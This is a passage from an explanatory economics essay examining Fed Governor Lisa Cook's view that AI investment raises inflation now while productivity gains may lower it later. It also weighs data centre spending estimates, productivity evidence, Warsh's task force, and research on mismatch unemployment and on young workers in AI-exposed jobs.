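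Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made a similar point about timing on 19 November. He told a conference of Brazil's central bank that AI could affect both demand and supply, but at different times. He said the buildout was currently raising demand and inflation (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Cook was therefore not alone at the Fed in this view, but Jefferson's agreement adds little new evidence because Fed officials work from much the same data and staff analysis.

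### How Fed economists measure the investment

Cook's warning depends heavily on how much of the promised spending is still to come. Official statistics don't report total data centre investment. They record the buildings in one category and the servers in another, which also includes ordinary office computers.

Many analysts instead use the big technology companies' capital expenditure, which is their spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion this way in 2024, and the Minneapolis Fed cites a projection that the figure will approach $1 trillion by 2027. McKay compared this with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that the companies' figures include spending unrelated to AI and leave out some of the data centres they rent.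 These companies also build abroad, so the comparison overstates their share of American investment.

Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, built an estimate from individual projects. All five are economists at the Fed. Cook cited their working paper at Stanford for her $1.5 trillion, along with an updated set of data that Brandsaas publishes online. The method has four steps:

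1. They take every American data centre project from the records of Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building plans, from 2003 to September 2025. The planned cost usually covers the equipment as well as the building.
2. From past projects, they estimate how long developers take to start building (about a year), how long construction lasts, and how many plans they abandon (about 33%).
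3. They use those estimates to simulate which of the current plans go ahead, many times over.
4. They spread the cost of each project evenly over its construction period, and add up all the projects under construction in a given month.

Investment in month *t* is the sum of *V*/*T* over the projects under construction that month, where *V* is a project's total cost and *T* is the number of months it takes to build. A data centre that costs $2.4 billion and takes 24 months to build adds $100 million in each month of construction.

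Spreading the cost evenly is a compromise, because most of the building work is done early and the servers, which cost more than the building, go in later. On very large building projects that last more than three years, contractors typically complete half the work by value in the first year and 90% by the end of the second.

To check the method, the economists compared their project-based estimate with a total they built from official data. They estimated how much businesses would have spent on computers if the trend from 2015 to 2022 had continued, counted everything above that as data centre equipment, and added the official figure for data centre buildings. The two totals were close for recent years. The check is useful but not independent, because the Census Bureau also uses Dodge's records to measure construction.

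Their average forecast was for investment to rise from about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025 and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. For 2027 they forecast between $360 billion and $930 billion. The low figure assumes that companies announce new plans at a quarter of the 2024–25 pace, and the high figure assumes twice that pace.

Announced plans have grown from just over $1 trillion in autumn 2025 to the $2 trillion Cook cited. This makes the low scenario look unlikely, even if the totals are not perfectly comparable.

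### How much of the $2 trillion companies have spent

A rough calculation from the forecasts also suggests that Cook was right, by a wide margin, to say companies had spent only a fraction of the total. If investment rose steadily between the dates that Brandsaas and colleagues give, companies spent about $300 billion from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, or 15% of the $2 trillion total. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because part of the $300 billion is a forecast and some of the money may have gone to projects outside Cook's total.

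The economists' figures are not adjusted for inflation, and Cook's total does not seem to be either. A company that planned to spend $1 billion on servers may now have to spend $1.3 billion for the same machines. Some of the growth in announced investment could therefore reflect higher chip prices rather than more data centres or more demand for electricians.

The method has other limits. It leaves out the software that runs data centres, and the official total used to check it could include ordinary laptops if businesses bought unusually many. The abandonment rate is based on two decades in which few projects were as large as the biggest ones now in planning. Beyond about a year, the results depend mostly on plans that companies have not yet made.

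### Imported equipment

Much of the money will leave the country. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip, according to Soto and colleagues. When an American company buys a server full of foreign chips, its order supports production in Asia. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment added considerably to American growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but that imports cancelled much of this contribution in quarters when they rose sharply.

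The objection is correct, so $2 trillion greatly overstates the demand for American labour and materials. In the first half of 2025, companies were spending about $40 billion a year on data centre buildings, and most of a data centre's value is in its equipment.

Imports do not ease the competition for local resources, however. A company can order its chips from South Korea, but it needs American electricians to install them and American power plants to run them. A server adds to investment only in the year the company buys it, but it adds to the demand for electricity for as long as it operates. A slowdown in investment would therefore ease the pressure on builders long before it eased the pressure on the power grid.

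### Projects that nobody builds

If developers abandoned a third of the $2 trillion in Cook's pipeline, in line with the historical rate, about $1.3 trillion would remain. That is more than four times the roughly $300 billion that companies had spent by mid-2026.

Industrial Info, a company that sells data on construction projects, counted about 1,800 American data centres due to start construction between 2025 and 2027, at a total cost of $1.39 trillion. It gave about 1,400 of them only a "medium" probability. In five months the number of projects had grown by 17% and their total cost by 65%. This raised the average cost from about $545 million to $770 million, so the total now depends more on decisions about individual projects.

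Many of the decisions will depend on credit. In May Cook noted that the biggest technology companies were selling bonds to pay for AI infrastructure, and that smaller developers were borrowing from private debt funds. If lenders became nervous, most of the largest companies could probably keep building, but smaller developers might have to stop, and the abandonment rate would then rise well above a third.

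Cancelled projects would reduce the demand for builders and chips, but they might not reduce electricity bills. Utilities plan years ahead, and some start building power plants and lines for data centres that are still only planned. If a developer then cancels, the utility's remaining customers have to pay for what it built, unless the contract makes the developer cover the cost.

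## When AI productivity gains could lower inflation

A data centre pushes prices up while companies build and equip it. Once it is running, it could help lower inflation if the businesses that use it produce more with the same staff. In Oakland, Cook forecast that such productivity gains would bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", but she did not expect them "to arrive in time to offset the broadening inflationary pressure later this year", Irwin reports.

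Her statement about 2026 was safe because only three months of the year remained. Her forecast for the following years is harder to judge because it would fit inflation falling by half a point in 2027 or by a tenth of a point in 2029, which would mean very different things for the Fed. When Cook met Williams three days later, she told him she worried about "when the productivity gains that would produce disinflation will come" (Saphir's report).

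### Unit labour cost

Productivity affects prices mainly through unit labour cost, which is hourly pay divided by output per hour. If a bakery pays a worker $20 an hour and the worker makes 40 loaves an hour, labour costs 50 cents a loaf.

Suppose the worker's pay rises 4%, to $20.80. If output rises 2%, to 40.8 loaves an hour, labour costs about 51 cents a loaf, 2% more than before. If output rises 2.5%, to 41 loaves, the labour cost is about 50.7 cents a loaf, an increase of 1.5%. For small changes, growth in unit labour cost roughly equals wage growth minus productivity growth.

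| Wage growth | Productivity growth | Growth in unit labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4.5% | 2.5% | 2% |

In the last row, the bakery's workers are more productive but have won a larger raise, so the bakery has no saving to pass on. In the middle row, the bakery does have a saving, but the owner may keep it as profit. Inflation falls only to the extent that customers get the benefit. Warsh has asked whether the gains from AI will go to workers, to consumers through lower prices or to the owners of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Who receives the gains matters as much for inflation as their size.

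Pay also tends to catch up with productivity over the years, as firms compete for workers who have become more valuable. Faster productivity growth can therefore hold inflation down for a while, but not permanently.

Core inflation was 3% in August 2026. For productivity alone to bring it down to 2%, productivity growth would have to rise by a percentage point, pay would have to keep growing at the same pace, and firms would have to pass all the savings on to customers. The internet boom of the late 1990s raised American productivity growth by a little more than a percentage point, and economists remember it as exceptional. The effect of a smaller improvement on inflation could reasonably be called "modest."

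### Why inflation can rise first

Productivity gains lower costs only when they arrive, but people can spend more as soon as they expect them. An economy might be able to produce 100 units of goods this year and, thanks to AI, 105 in five years. If households and companies borrow in anticipation and try to buy 101 units now, they bid up prices because the extra output doesn't exist yet.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, modeled this problem in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). They scored industries by how exposed their work is to AI. In their model, industries buy from one another, and AI permanently raises productivity by different amounts in each. The effect on inflation depended on whether people expected the gains.

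- If households and firms do not foresee the gains, output rises before spending does, and inflation falls at first. Later, higher incomes raise demand and bring moderate inflation.
- If they do foresee the gains, they spend and invest more straight away, and inflation rises immediately.

Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, write that demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. People who are out of work for a long time spend less, which would hold prices down.

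The United States in late 2026 looked much more like the second case. Companies were investing heavily in AI, and share prices already reflected large expected profits. But most households had low confidence and their spending was growing slowly, so they did not seem to expect to become rich. If the optimism is concentrated among companies and shareholders, the early burst of inflation should be smaller than it would be if everyone were optimistic.

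The model supports Cook's sequence, in which inflation rises first and eases later, but it doesn't show when the easing would begin. In the model, for the same overall rise in productivity, output grows twice as much if AI improves industries that make consumer goods and services as it does if AI improves those that make investment goods. Programming is among the jobs that AI has changed most, and much of what programmers produce is software for businesses, which counts as investment. Faster programming may therefore raise total output less than an equal productivity gain in shops or restaurants would.

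### The precedents of electricity and computers

Cook has described AI as a general-purpose technology since her Toronto speech in 2023. Economists use the term for an invention that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. In her July 2025 speech, *AI: A Fed Policymaker's View*, Cook gave the printing press and electric power as examples.

Such technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. New York had a commercial power station in 1882, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the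 building to suit the work. For many owners, that made sense only once the old factory had worn out.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, nearly two decades after the first popular personal computers, and the faster growth lasted about ten years.

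In July 2025 Cook gave three reasons why AI had not spread further despite its rapid progress. Staff need training, which is harder for AI because it helps with judgement as well as routine steps. Large organisations learn by trying things and sharing what they learn, which takes time. Finally, when a technology is changing quickly, it is rational to be selective about which version to adopt. For example, some techniques for writing instructions for older AI models were pointless with newer ones. This last reason implies that faster progress can make some firms wait.

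Cook said at Stanford that by May 2026 businesses were adopting AI at an increasing rate, but many had not yet used it to change how they organise work. Their position was similar to that of the factories David described, which installed electric motors but kept their existing belts.

Cook already had doubts about the timing in August 2025, when she warned on a Boston Fed panel that a government planning an inflationary trade policy should not count on AI to offset the inflation, because the gains "may not come fast enough", according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*. But AI companies had told her the gains might come much sooner, since businesses were continuing to pursue AI while freezing other long-term projects.

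Her Oakland forecast was a firmer version of what she had said for more than a year. In July 2025 she said AI might raise prices at first, because adopting it might require a surge of investment. Investment did surge, and prices rose. She deserves some credit for that part of the prediction, but being right about investment doesn't show that she is right about when AI will lower inflation.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

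American labour productivity has been growing faster than its pre-pandemic rate of about 1.5% a year. Cook said so in May 2026, and in September the FOMC called productivity growth strong.

Quarterly productivity figures are too erratic to show much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% and hourly pay at 2.9%, so unit labour cost fell at a rate of 1.9%. If that had lasted, the Fed's inflation problem would have been over. But productivity had grown by only 1.9% over the year to that quarter, which was good but not extraordinary.

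The first half of 2026 does not look like an AI productivity boom either. Output grew at a pace of 1.8%, so output per hour across the economy cannot have grown faster than that unless total hours worked fell.

Even where productivity growth has improved, AI is only one possible reason. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee (2026) recalled arguing a year and a half earlier that the faster growth looked related to technology or AI and, if so, might last several years. He acknowledged that the data were noisy and that others attributed the improvement to one-time changes after Covid or to working from home.

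If productivity growth had already picked up by late 2024, as his timing implies, AI is a less likely cause, because few businesses were using it for much at that point. Other kinds of technology or cautious hiring could have been responsible. In May Cook described a "low-hire environment", and a firm that meets rising demand without hiring will have higher output per hour, at least until its employees are exhausted.

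Heavy investment in data centres can also raise labour productivity even if the new technology is no better than the old, because workers with more equipment usually produce more. This gain is real, but companies have to pay for the equipment, so the saving in labour costs overstates the total saving.

Alberto Musalem, the president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an optimist about AI and productivity. But in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, he finds the data "inconclusive" on whether productivity has entered a lasting period of faster growth. That is the fairest reading of the figures up to the autumn of 2026, which could easily include an effect from AI but can't be used to measure it.

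### How firms are using AI

According to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they used AI in their business functions. This figure gives a two-person shop the same weight as a national chain, so it can be a poor guide to the share of work that AI affects. It also misses employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

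The Fed's 2025 survey of small businesses comes closer to testing the mechanism Cook relies on, because it covered labour costs. As Cook noted at Stanford, the vast majority of respondents said AI had not changed these costs, so those firms had no labour savings to pass on to customers. The survey is a year old and leaves out large companies, which have more money to spend on AI, but it is still better evidence on inflation than a count of how many firms have tried the technology.

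Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists at a Fed conference in November 2026 described the use of AI as "wide but shallow" and said firms, not the technology, were setting the pace of adoption. By June, companies and investors had begun to ask publicly whether AI was producing enough output and efficiency to justify the huge cost of deploying it, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

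In 2025 Cook cited research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that people had adopted generative AI at about the same pace as personal computers at work, and faster outside it. This is a mixed sign, because personal computers took a long time to show up in the productivity figures.

### How large the gain might be

Published estimates of AI's total effect on productivity vary greatly, mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on by the average cost saving on those tasks.

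He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a labour saving of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of a task, so the saving on the total cost was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make no visible difference to inflation.

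Those experiments used the AI of 2022 and 2023, which mostly answered questions and drafted text. By late 2026, AI could carry out long programming jobs by itself. The table uses Acemoglu's formula with different assumptions to show how much the result depends on them. The 80% saving comes from one technology executive, who gave the Fed that figure for software development.

| Share of all tasks AI takes on | Labour saving on those tasks | Productivity gain over ten years | Average gain per year |
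|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 4.6% | 80% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 80% | 8.6% | 0.8 points |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's framework with their own reading of the research and got a middle estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade once it was widely used.

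A gain of 0.7 points a year would be enough to produce Cook's "modest disinflation", even if consumers got only half of it. But these estimates are all ten-year averages. If businesses spend the first four years learning and reorganising, the early gains will be well below the average and the later ones above it. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, which the biggest optimists care about most.

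### Warsh's argument

Warsh has described AI's productivity gains as a positive supply shock. Such a shock increases what the economy can produce, whereas a negative one, such as an oil crisis, reduces it and raises prices. After a positive shock, spending can grow faster without pushing up prices. Rugaber (2026) explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that the Fed might then be able to lower interest rates.

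Warsh was more tentative at Jackson Hole on 28 August 2026. He said in *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists had predicted a couple of years earlier, and that the potential for substantially higher growth was increasing. But he left open whether and when AI will cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, whether it will complement workers or compete with them, and whether the next models will need even more capital or AI itself will find cheaper ways to build them.

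His question about capital bears on Cook's worry. If new models need ever more data centres, they will keep straining the supply of chips and electricians even as the productivity gains arrive. That strain could ease before the gains fade if engineers learn to do more with the equipment they have.

Warsh also asked who would profit. At first, much of the money might go to AI companies, chip makers, power producers and other owners of scarce resources. Whether customers benefit later depends partly on the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that companies use to measure and charge for the use of AI models. He wondered whether the price of older models would fall almost to the cost of running them, while buyers paid more and more for the best ones.

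He was not arguing for lower rates in 2026. He said the recommendations of his task force on AI would have "no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture", and less than three weeks later he voted with Cook for a rate rise. They disagree mostly about what the Fed should expect in later years.

On 16 November he spoke about the subject again in San Francisco. By then the Fed was calling AI "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term in an executive order. Researchers normally reserve it for AI far more capable than any human, but the Fed also uses it for the technology that businesses already have.

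Warsh's main argument there was that AI "could supercharge idea generation". If it did so broadly, he said, growth could stay well above its long-run average. An ordinary labour-saving machine raises productivity once, when a firm installs it, but a machine that helps people invent other machines could raise it every year. This is the best reason to think that estimates like Acemoglu's are too low, although a new drug or battery still needs testing, factories and customers before it affects costs.

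He also described three scenarios that the Fed's staff had begun to model, as EconoTimes' *Fed Outlines Three Super Intelligence Scenarios for U.S. Jobs and Growth* (2026) reports:

- Workers and owners of capital both gain. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment.
- Growth is just as strong, but automation displaces some workers and unemployment rises.
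- The investment disappoints. Share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment rises, though the economy may later recover without the expected productivity gains.

Warsh said these were illustrations, not forecasts. Rugaber notes that he did not mention inflation, even though government figures had just shown it speeding up. Inflation could fall in any of the three scenarios. In the last scenario, it would fall because people had less to spend, so a drop in inflation in 2028 would not by itself prove that the productivity gains Cook described had arrived.

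### The task force and its conference

The San Francisco speech opened a conference for the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, one of five task forces the Fed announced in June 2026. The task force's job is to assess the economic effects of new general-purpose technologies and report to the FOMC, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026).

All three members have ties to the AI industry. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist, Asha Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, and Charles Jones is a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. They know the technology well, but their employers and investments stand to gain if the Fed is optimistic about it. Eight of the conference's 13 outside speakers also came from business.

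Andreessen told the conference that both "utopians" and "doomers" would find AI's economic effects disappointingly small (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). He argued that innovation raises productivity and lowers prices in industries such as technology and media, but that regulation and weak competition hold back change in health care, education and housing, so productivity growth there "may not grow very much".

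Housing and health care make up roughly a third of American consumer spending. If AI lowered inflation by one percentage point in everything else but not at all in those two, total inflation would fall by about two-thirds of a point. Andreessen's argument therefore implies a smaller drop in inflation, but still a useful one. These industries also change slowly for reasons other than regulation, such as the limit on how many patients a nurse can wash in an hour.

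Executives at the conference gave more hopeful accounts. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said tools that transcribe appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Andreessen considers health care one of the industries resistant to change.

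These are large gains on particular tasks, and they don't automatically lower prices. If engineers account for a fifth of a company's costs, an 80% saving on their work would cut its total costs by 16%, but the company may instead build five times as many features. A doctor who used to finish paperwork at home may now have more free time, but the hospital's cost per patient won't fall unless the doctor sees more patients.

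Consumer software prices rose 17% in the year to June 2026, even though AI has probably raised productivity in software more than in almost any other industry. Scarce computing power and new features may account for much of the increase, but software is where Andreessen's theory most strongly predicts falling prices.

The conference produced no agreed findings, and the task force had not settled who would gain from AI. Warsh had asked for recommendations by the end of 2026 but warned in October that some of the five groups might miss the deadline.

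If firms set the pace, as the conference's economists said, AI could keep improving quickly and still take years to affect prices, because people and organisations have to change how they work first. That may be harder than AI's best-known feats suggest, because nobody can test a plan to reorganise a hospital the way they can test a program. Even spectacular results in mathematics and programming would then be a poor guide to next year's unit labour costs.

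### Jefferson's speech of 13 November

Three days before the conference, Philip Jefferson gave a speech on productivity at the University of California, San Diego. In *New technology, old questions*, Jefferson (2026) discussed how faster productivity growth would affect interest rates, which Warsh's argument tends to leave out.

Jefferson said that if AI permanently raises productivity growth, firms may want to invest more. They would then need more funding, and competition for it would raise interest rates. Rugaber points out that interest rates could therefore end up higher even if inflation came down. Warsh, by contrast, argues that the same productivity gains could lead to lower rates.

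Warsh emphasises that extra supply holds prices down, while Jefferson emphasises that profitable opportunities make borrowers willing to pay higher interest rates. Both effects can happen at once, and their relative size determines whether rates rise or fall. Jefferson's view on inflation is close to Cook's, and in his 19 November remarks he gave no estimate of when productivity might ease price pressures, Schneider notes.

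### The case for a faster effect

Cook may still be too cautious. The history of electricity is a weaker guide to AI than it looks, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need for AI. When an AI company improves its model, every customer can have the better version the same day.

New companies can also organise around AI from the start, so they don't need to reorganise. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, told the conference that twice as many new businesses were launching on its platform each week as a year earlier, an unprecedented jump in its 15 years. According to Brown, start-ups are more willing than established firms to let AI develop products and fix faults by itself. If they can undercut older rivals, prices could fall before most large companies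 have finished their pilot projects.

Spending on AI is growing far faster than electricity ever did. Warsh cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. That is about 0.3% of American output, which is more than $30 trillion a year. If customers get a dollar of benefit beyond the price for each dollar they spend, the benefit would be only 0.3% of output even if every customer were American. A gain that small is easy to miss in noisy data. After one more year of growth at the same pace, it would be about 2% of output and easy to see.

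Such growth may not continue, and companies may be paying for AI in 2026 as much out of hope as because of results. But something that grows sixfold a year looks negligible until shortly before it becomes large, so weak evidence in the productivity figures so far is not a strong reason to expect little in 2027 or 2028. On this view, "within the next few years" could mean 18 months.

The gains from faster productivity growth would still have to reach consumers. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* warns that unemployment and labour force participation may respond too slowly for the Fed to judge from them which AI scenario is unfolding. Labour's share of income responds sooner. In the projections discussed there, that share falls several percentage points further by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly.

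That share equals unit labour cost divided by the price of output. When the share falls, prices are rising faster than unit labour cost, and the owners of companies are keeping some of the savings. If labour's share fell from 60% to 57% over four years, prices would have risen about 5% more than unit labour cost, or 1.3 points a year. A burst of productivity growth large enough to solve the Fed's problem could then go mostly into profits, with little benefit to shoppers.

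## AI's effect on jobs so far

Irwin reports that Cook, speaking in Oakland, saw only limited evidence of widespread disruption from AI so far. According to Eastmoney, she added that unemployment had been trending down and that other indicators showed a labour market roughly in balance and slowly improving. But she has warned that some workers will lose their jobs. Those who keep their jobs also lose out if company owners keep most of the gains from AI.

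Cook had sounded more worried seven months earlier. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), delivered to business economists in Washington on 24 February, she said the country appeared to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations," and she thought it had already begun. Employers wanted fewer coders, unemployment among recent graduates had risen over several years, and some firms were giving AI the tasks that new recruits used to do. But overall unemployment was only 4.3%, lay-offs were low, and she said it was too soon to see the effects in the national totals.

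The two speeches are compatible, because a labour market can be bad for coders and fine for most other people. Unemployment fell from 4.3% to 4.1% between the speeches, but coders and graduates may or may not have been doing any better.

In February Cook worried most that jobs may disappear before new ones appear, which could raise unemployment and lead some people to stop looking for work. She expects new kinds of work eventually, and said that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. The research she cited, by the economist David Autor and colleagues, measured the share of workers, not occupations, and found that most Americans now work in specialities that have appeared since 1940. This is encouraging about the long run, but the change took eight decades, and people who lose their jobs will need new ones much sooner.

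In the discussion after the speech, Cook said AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity figures, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. If AI's effects on employment take as long, total employment figures for 2026 would show little sign of them, whether or not a large disruption was coming.

### Unemployment with and without slack

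Unemployed people count as slack only if employers could hire them without raising inflation. If a restaurant lays off cooks because it has fewer customers, it can rehire them at about the same pay when customers return. The cooks' unemployment comes from weak demand, so lower interest rates can help by encouraging people to spend.

Suppose an insurer automates its claims department while a nearby hospital can't find nurses. The claims clerks are unemployed because of mismatch, which means there are vacancies but the clerks don't have the skills to fill them. If people spend more on health care, the hospital will offer higher pay to attract nurses from other hospitals. Prices will go up, and the clerks will still be out of work until they retrain.

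Nobody can directly observe the unemployment rate that is consistent with stable inflation, so economists try to estimate it. Labour market slack is the actual unemployment rate minus this rate.

Cook argued in February that AI could raise unemployment through mismatch. Her argument has four steps:

1. AI raises productivity, so the economy keeps growing strongly.
2. It also moves work between occupations and firms, and unemployment rises while people look for new jobs.
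3. Since spending is not weak, the rise in unemployment may not mean more slack.
4. The Fed influences employment through spending, so it may be unable to reduce this unemployment without adding to inflation.

Suppose unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5%. The American labour force has about 172 million people, so another 1.2 million would be out of work. Suppose also that 4.3% was initially the rate consistent with stable inflation. The table shows how much slack there would be, depending on the cause of the rise.

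| Cause of the rise | Rate consistent with stable inflation | Slack at 5% unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand only | 4.3% | 0.7 points, or 1.2 million people |
| Half weak demand, half mismatch | 4.65% | 0.35 points, or 0.6 million people |
| Mismatch only | 5% | None |

If weak demand is the whole problem, the Fed can cut interest rates until all 1.2 million people have found work, without necessarily raising inflation. But if the problem is entirely a mismatch between job seekers and openings, the same cuts would make employers compete for nurses and electricians who already have jobs. Unemployment might fall for a while, but wages and prices would rise faster.

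The economy grew in 2026, which fits the first step of the argument fairly well, although how much AI contributed is unsettled. The second step, a rise in unemployment, had not happened by November, when unemployment was lower than in February. Cook was describing a danger, and she said monetary policy "may not be able to" help.

The third step is the most doubtful, because displaced workers can usually do other work. An unemployed programmer can apply for jobs in technical support, sales or teaching. Each extra applicant makes those vacancies easier to fill and holds down pay a little, so the programmer still adds some slack to the labor market. Mismatch is likely to be worst for workers such as a 55-year-old specialist in a town with one large employer. Young people, for whom there is the most evidence of harm so far, can change careers more easily.

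Cook suggested that education and workforce policies may address unemployment caused by skills mismatch better than interest rates can. A nursing course, for example, helps an unemployed claims clerk more than a lower mortgage rate does. But employers are more willing to train people when they can't find anyone with the right experience, so a strong economy can also reduce mismatch, though slowly and at some risk of higher inflation.

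### Telling mismatch from weak demand

The Fed faced this question in August 2010, when unemployment was about 9.5%. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued that much of it came from a mismatch between workers and jobs, and said the Fed could not turn construction workers into factory workers. He changed his mind within about two years. Unemployment eventually fell below 4%, and inflation stayed under 2% for most of the decline, so the great majority of the 2010 unemployment had been slack.

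*Mismatch Unemployment* (2014), by Ayşegül Şahin and colleagues, estimated that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment around the 2008 recession. It was published five years after the recession ended. A Fed official in 2027 or 2028 would have much less time to judge how much mismatch was adding to unemployment.

Vacancies and wages can help show whether unemployment is rising because of weak demand or a mismatch between workers and jobs. Employers advertise fewer jobs when demand is weak, but during a mismatch they keep advertising, and pay rises in occupations that are short of workers. These signs can be hard to interpret because some firms leave up advertisements for jobs they don't plan to fill, and AI could cause mismatch in one industry while higher interest rates weaken demand in another.

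Displaced workers also spend less, so mismatch can create slack. The direct effect is probably small. If the 1.2 million people in the illustration each cut their spending by $20,000 a year, the total would be $24 billion, or about 0.1% of American consumer spending. Fear of losing a job could reduce spending more. If a fifth of the people who still had jobs each cut back by $2,000 because they thought they might lose them, spending would fall by about $66 billion. Cook's argument is therefore strongest if AI displaces a limited number of people and other workers feel secure in their jobs.

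### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has already harmed some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026). The paper covers millions of American workers through June 2026, using payroll records from ADP, the country's largest provider of payroll software. It groups occupations by their exposure to AI and tracks employment in each group by age.

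They found no evidence of widespread job displacement, which agrees with what Cook said a month later. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% figure is the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups starts at 100. If it grows to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap puts the exposed group at about 89. If it grows to 123, the exposed group is still at about 100, so its employment has not fallen. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and much less because young people left or lost their jobs.

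On the same measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language essay about the research. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had a headline figure of 16%, but that was adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so the rise from 15% to 19% is the fairer comparison.

Several findings suggest that AI plays a role. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist human work. The gap also remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or when they account for remote work and for how sensitive different jobs are to higher interest rates. Overhiring by technology companies in 2021 therefore can't explain all of these findings.

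The revised paper also reports two weaknesses. First, the gap shrinks when the economists compare people with similar education. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, so part of the gap may reflect a poor job market for graduates in general, which could have causes other than AI. Second, some of the divergence began before generative AI was available. This is a serious problem because this type of comparison only works if the two groups would probably have moved together without AI.

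The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, so the 19% figure may not apply to the whole country.

When the statistical model controls for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the revised results also depend more on the model's exact form than the earlier ones did. This control separates a company that wants fewer young coders from one that is hiring fewer people of every kind. The 2025 version led with an estimate of this sort, so the revision weakens one of its best pieces of evidence.

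The paper presents its findings as early, descriptive indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. This seems right. Young people in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than their peers, and the gap is growing. AI is a plausible reason for part of the gap, but how large a part is still unknown.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to check whether AI was shutting young people out of work. The summer of 2026 was a good time to look for this effect. Unemployment among recent graduates is usually highest in the summer, when many of them start looking for jobs, and 2026 may have been the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to have a measurable effect.

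Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

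These results and the payroll results can both be true, because Fairlie and Wu measured whether graduates had work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured which occupations they were working in. A computer science graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll data.

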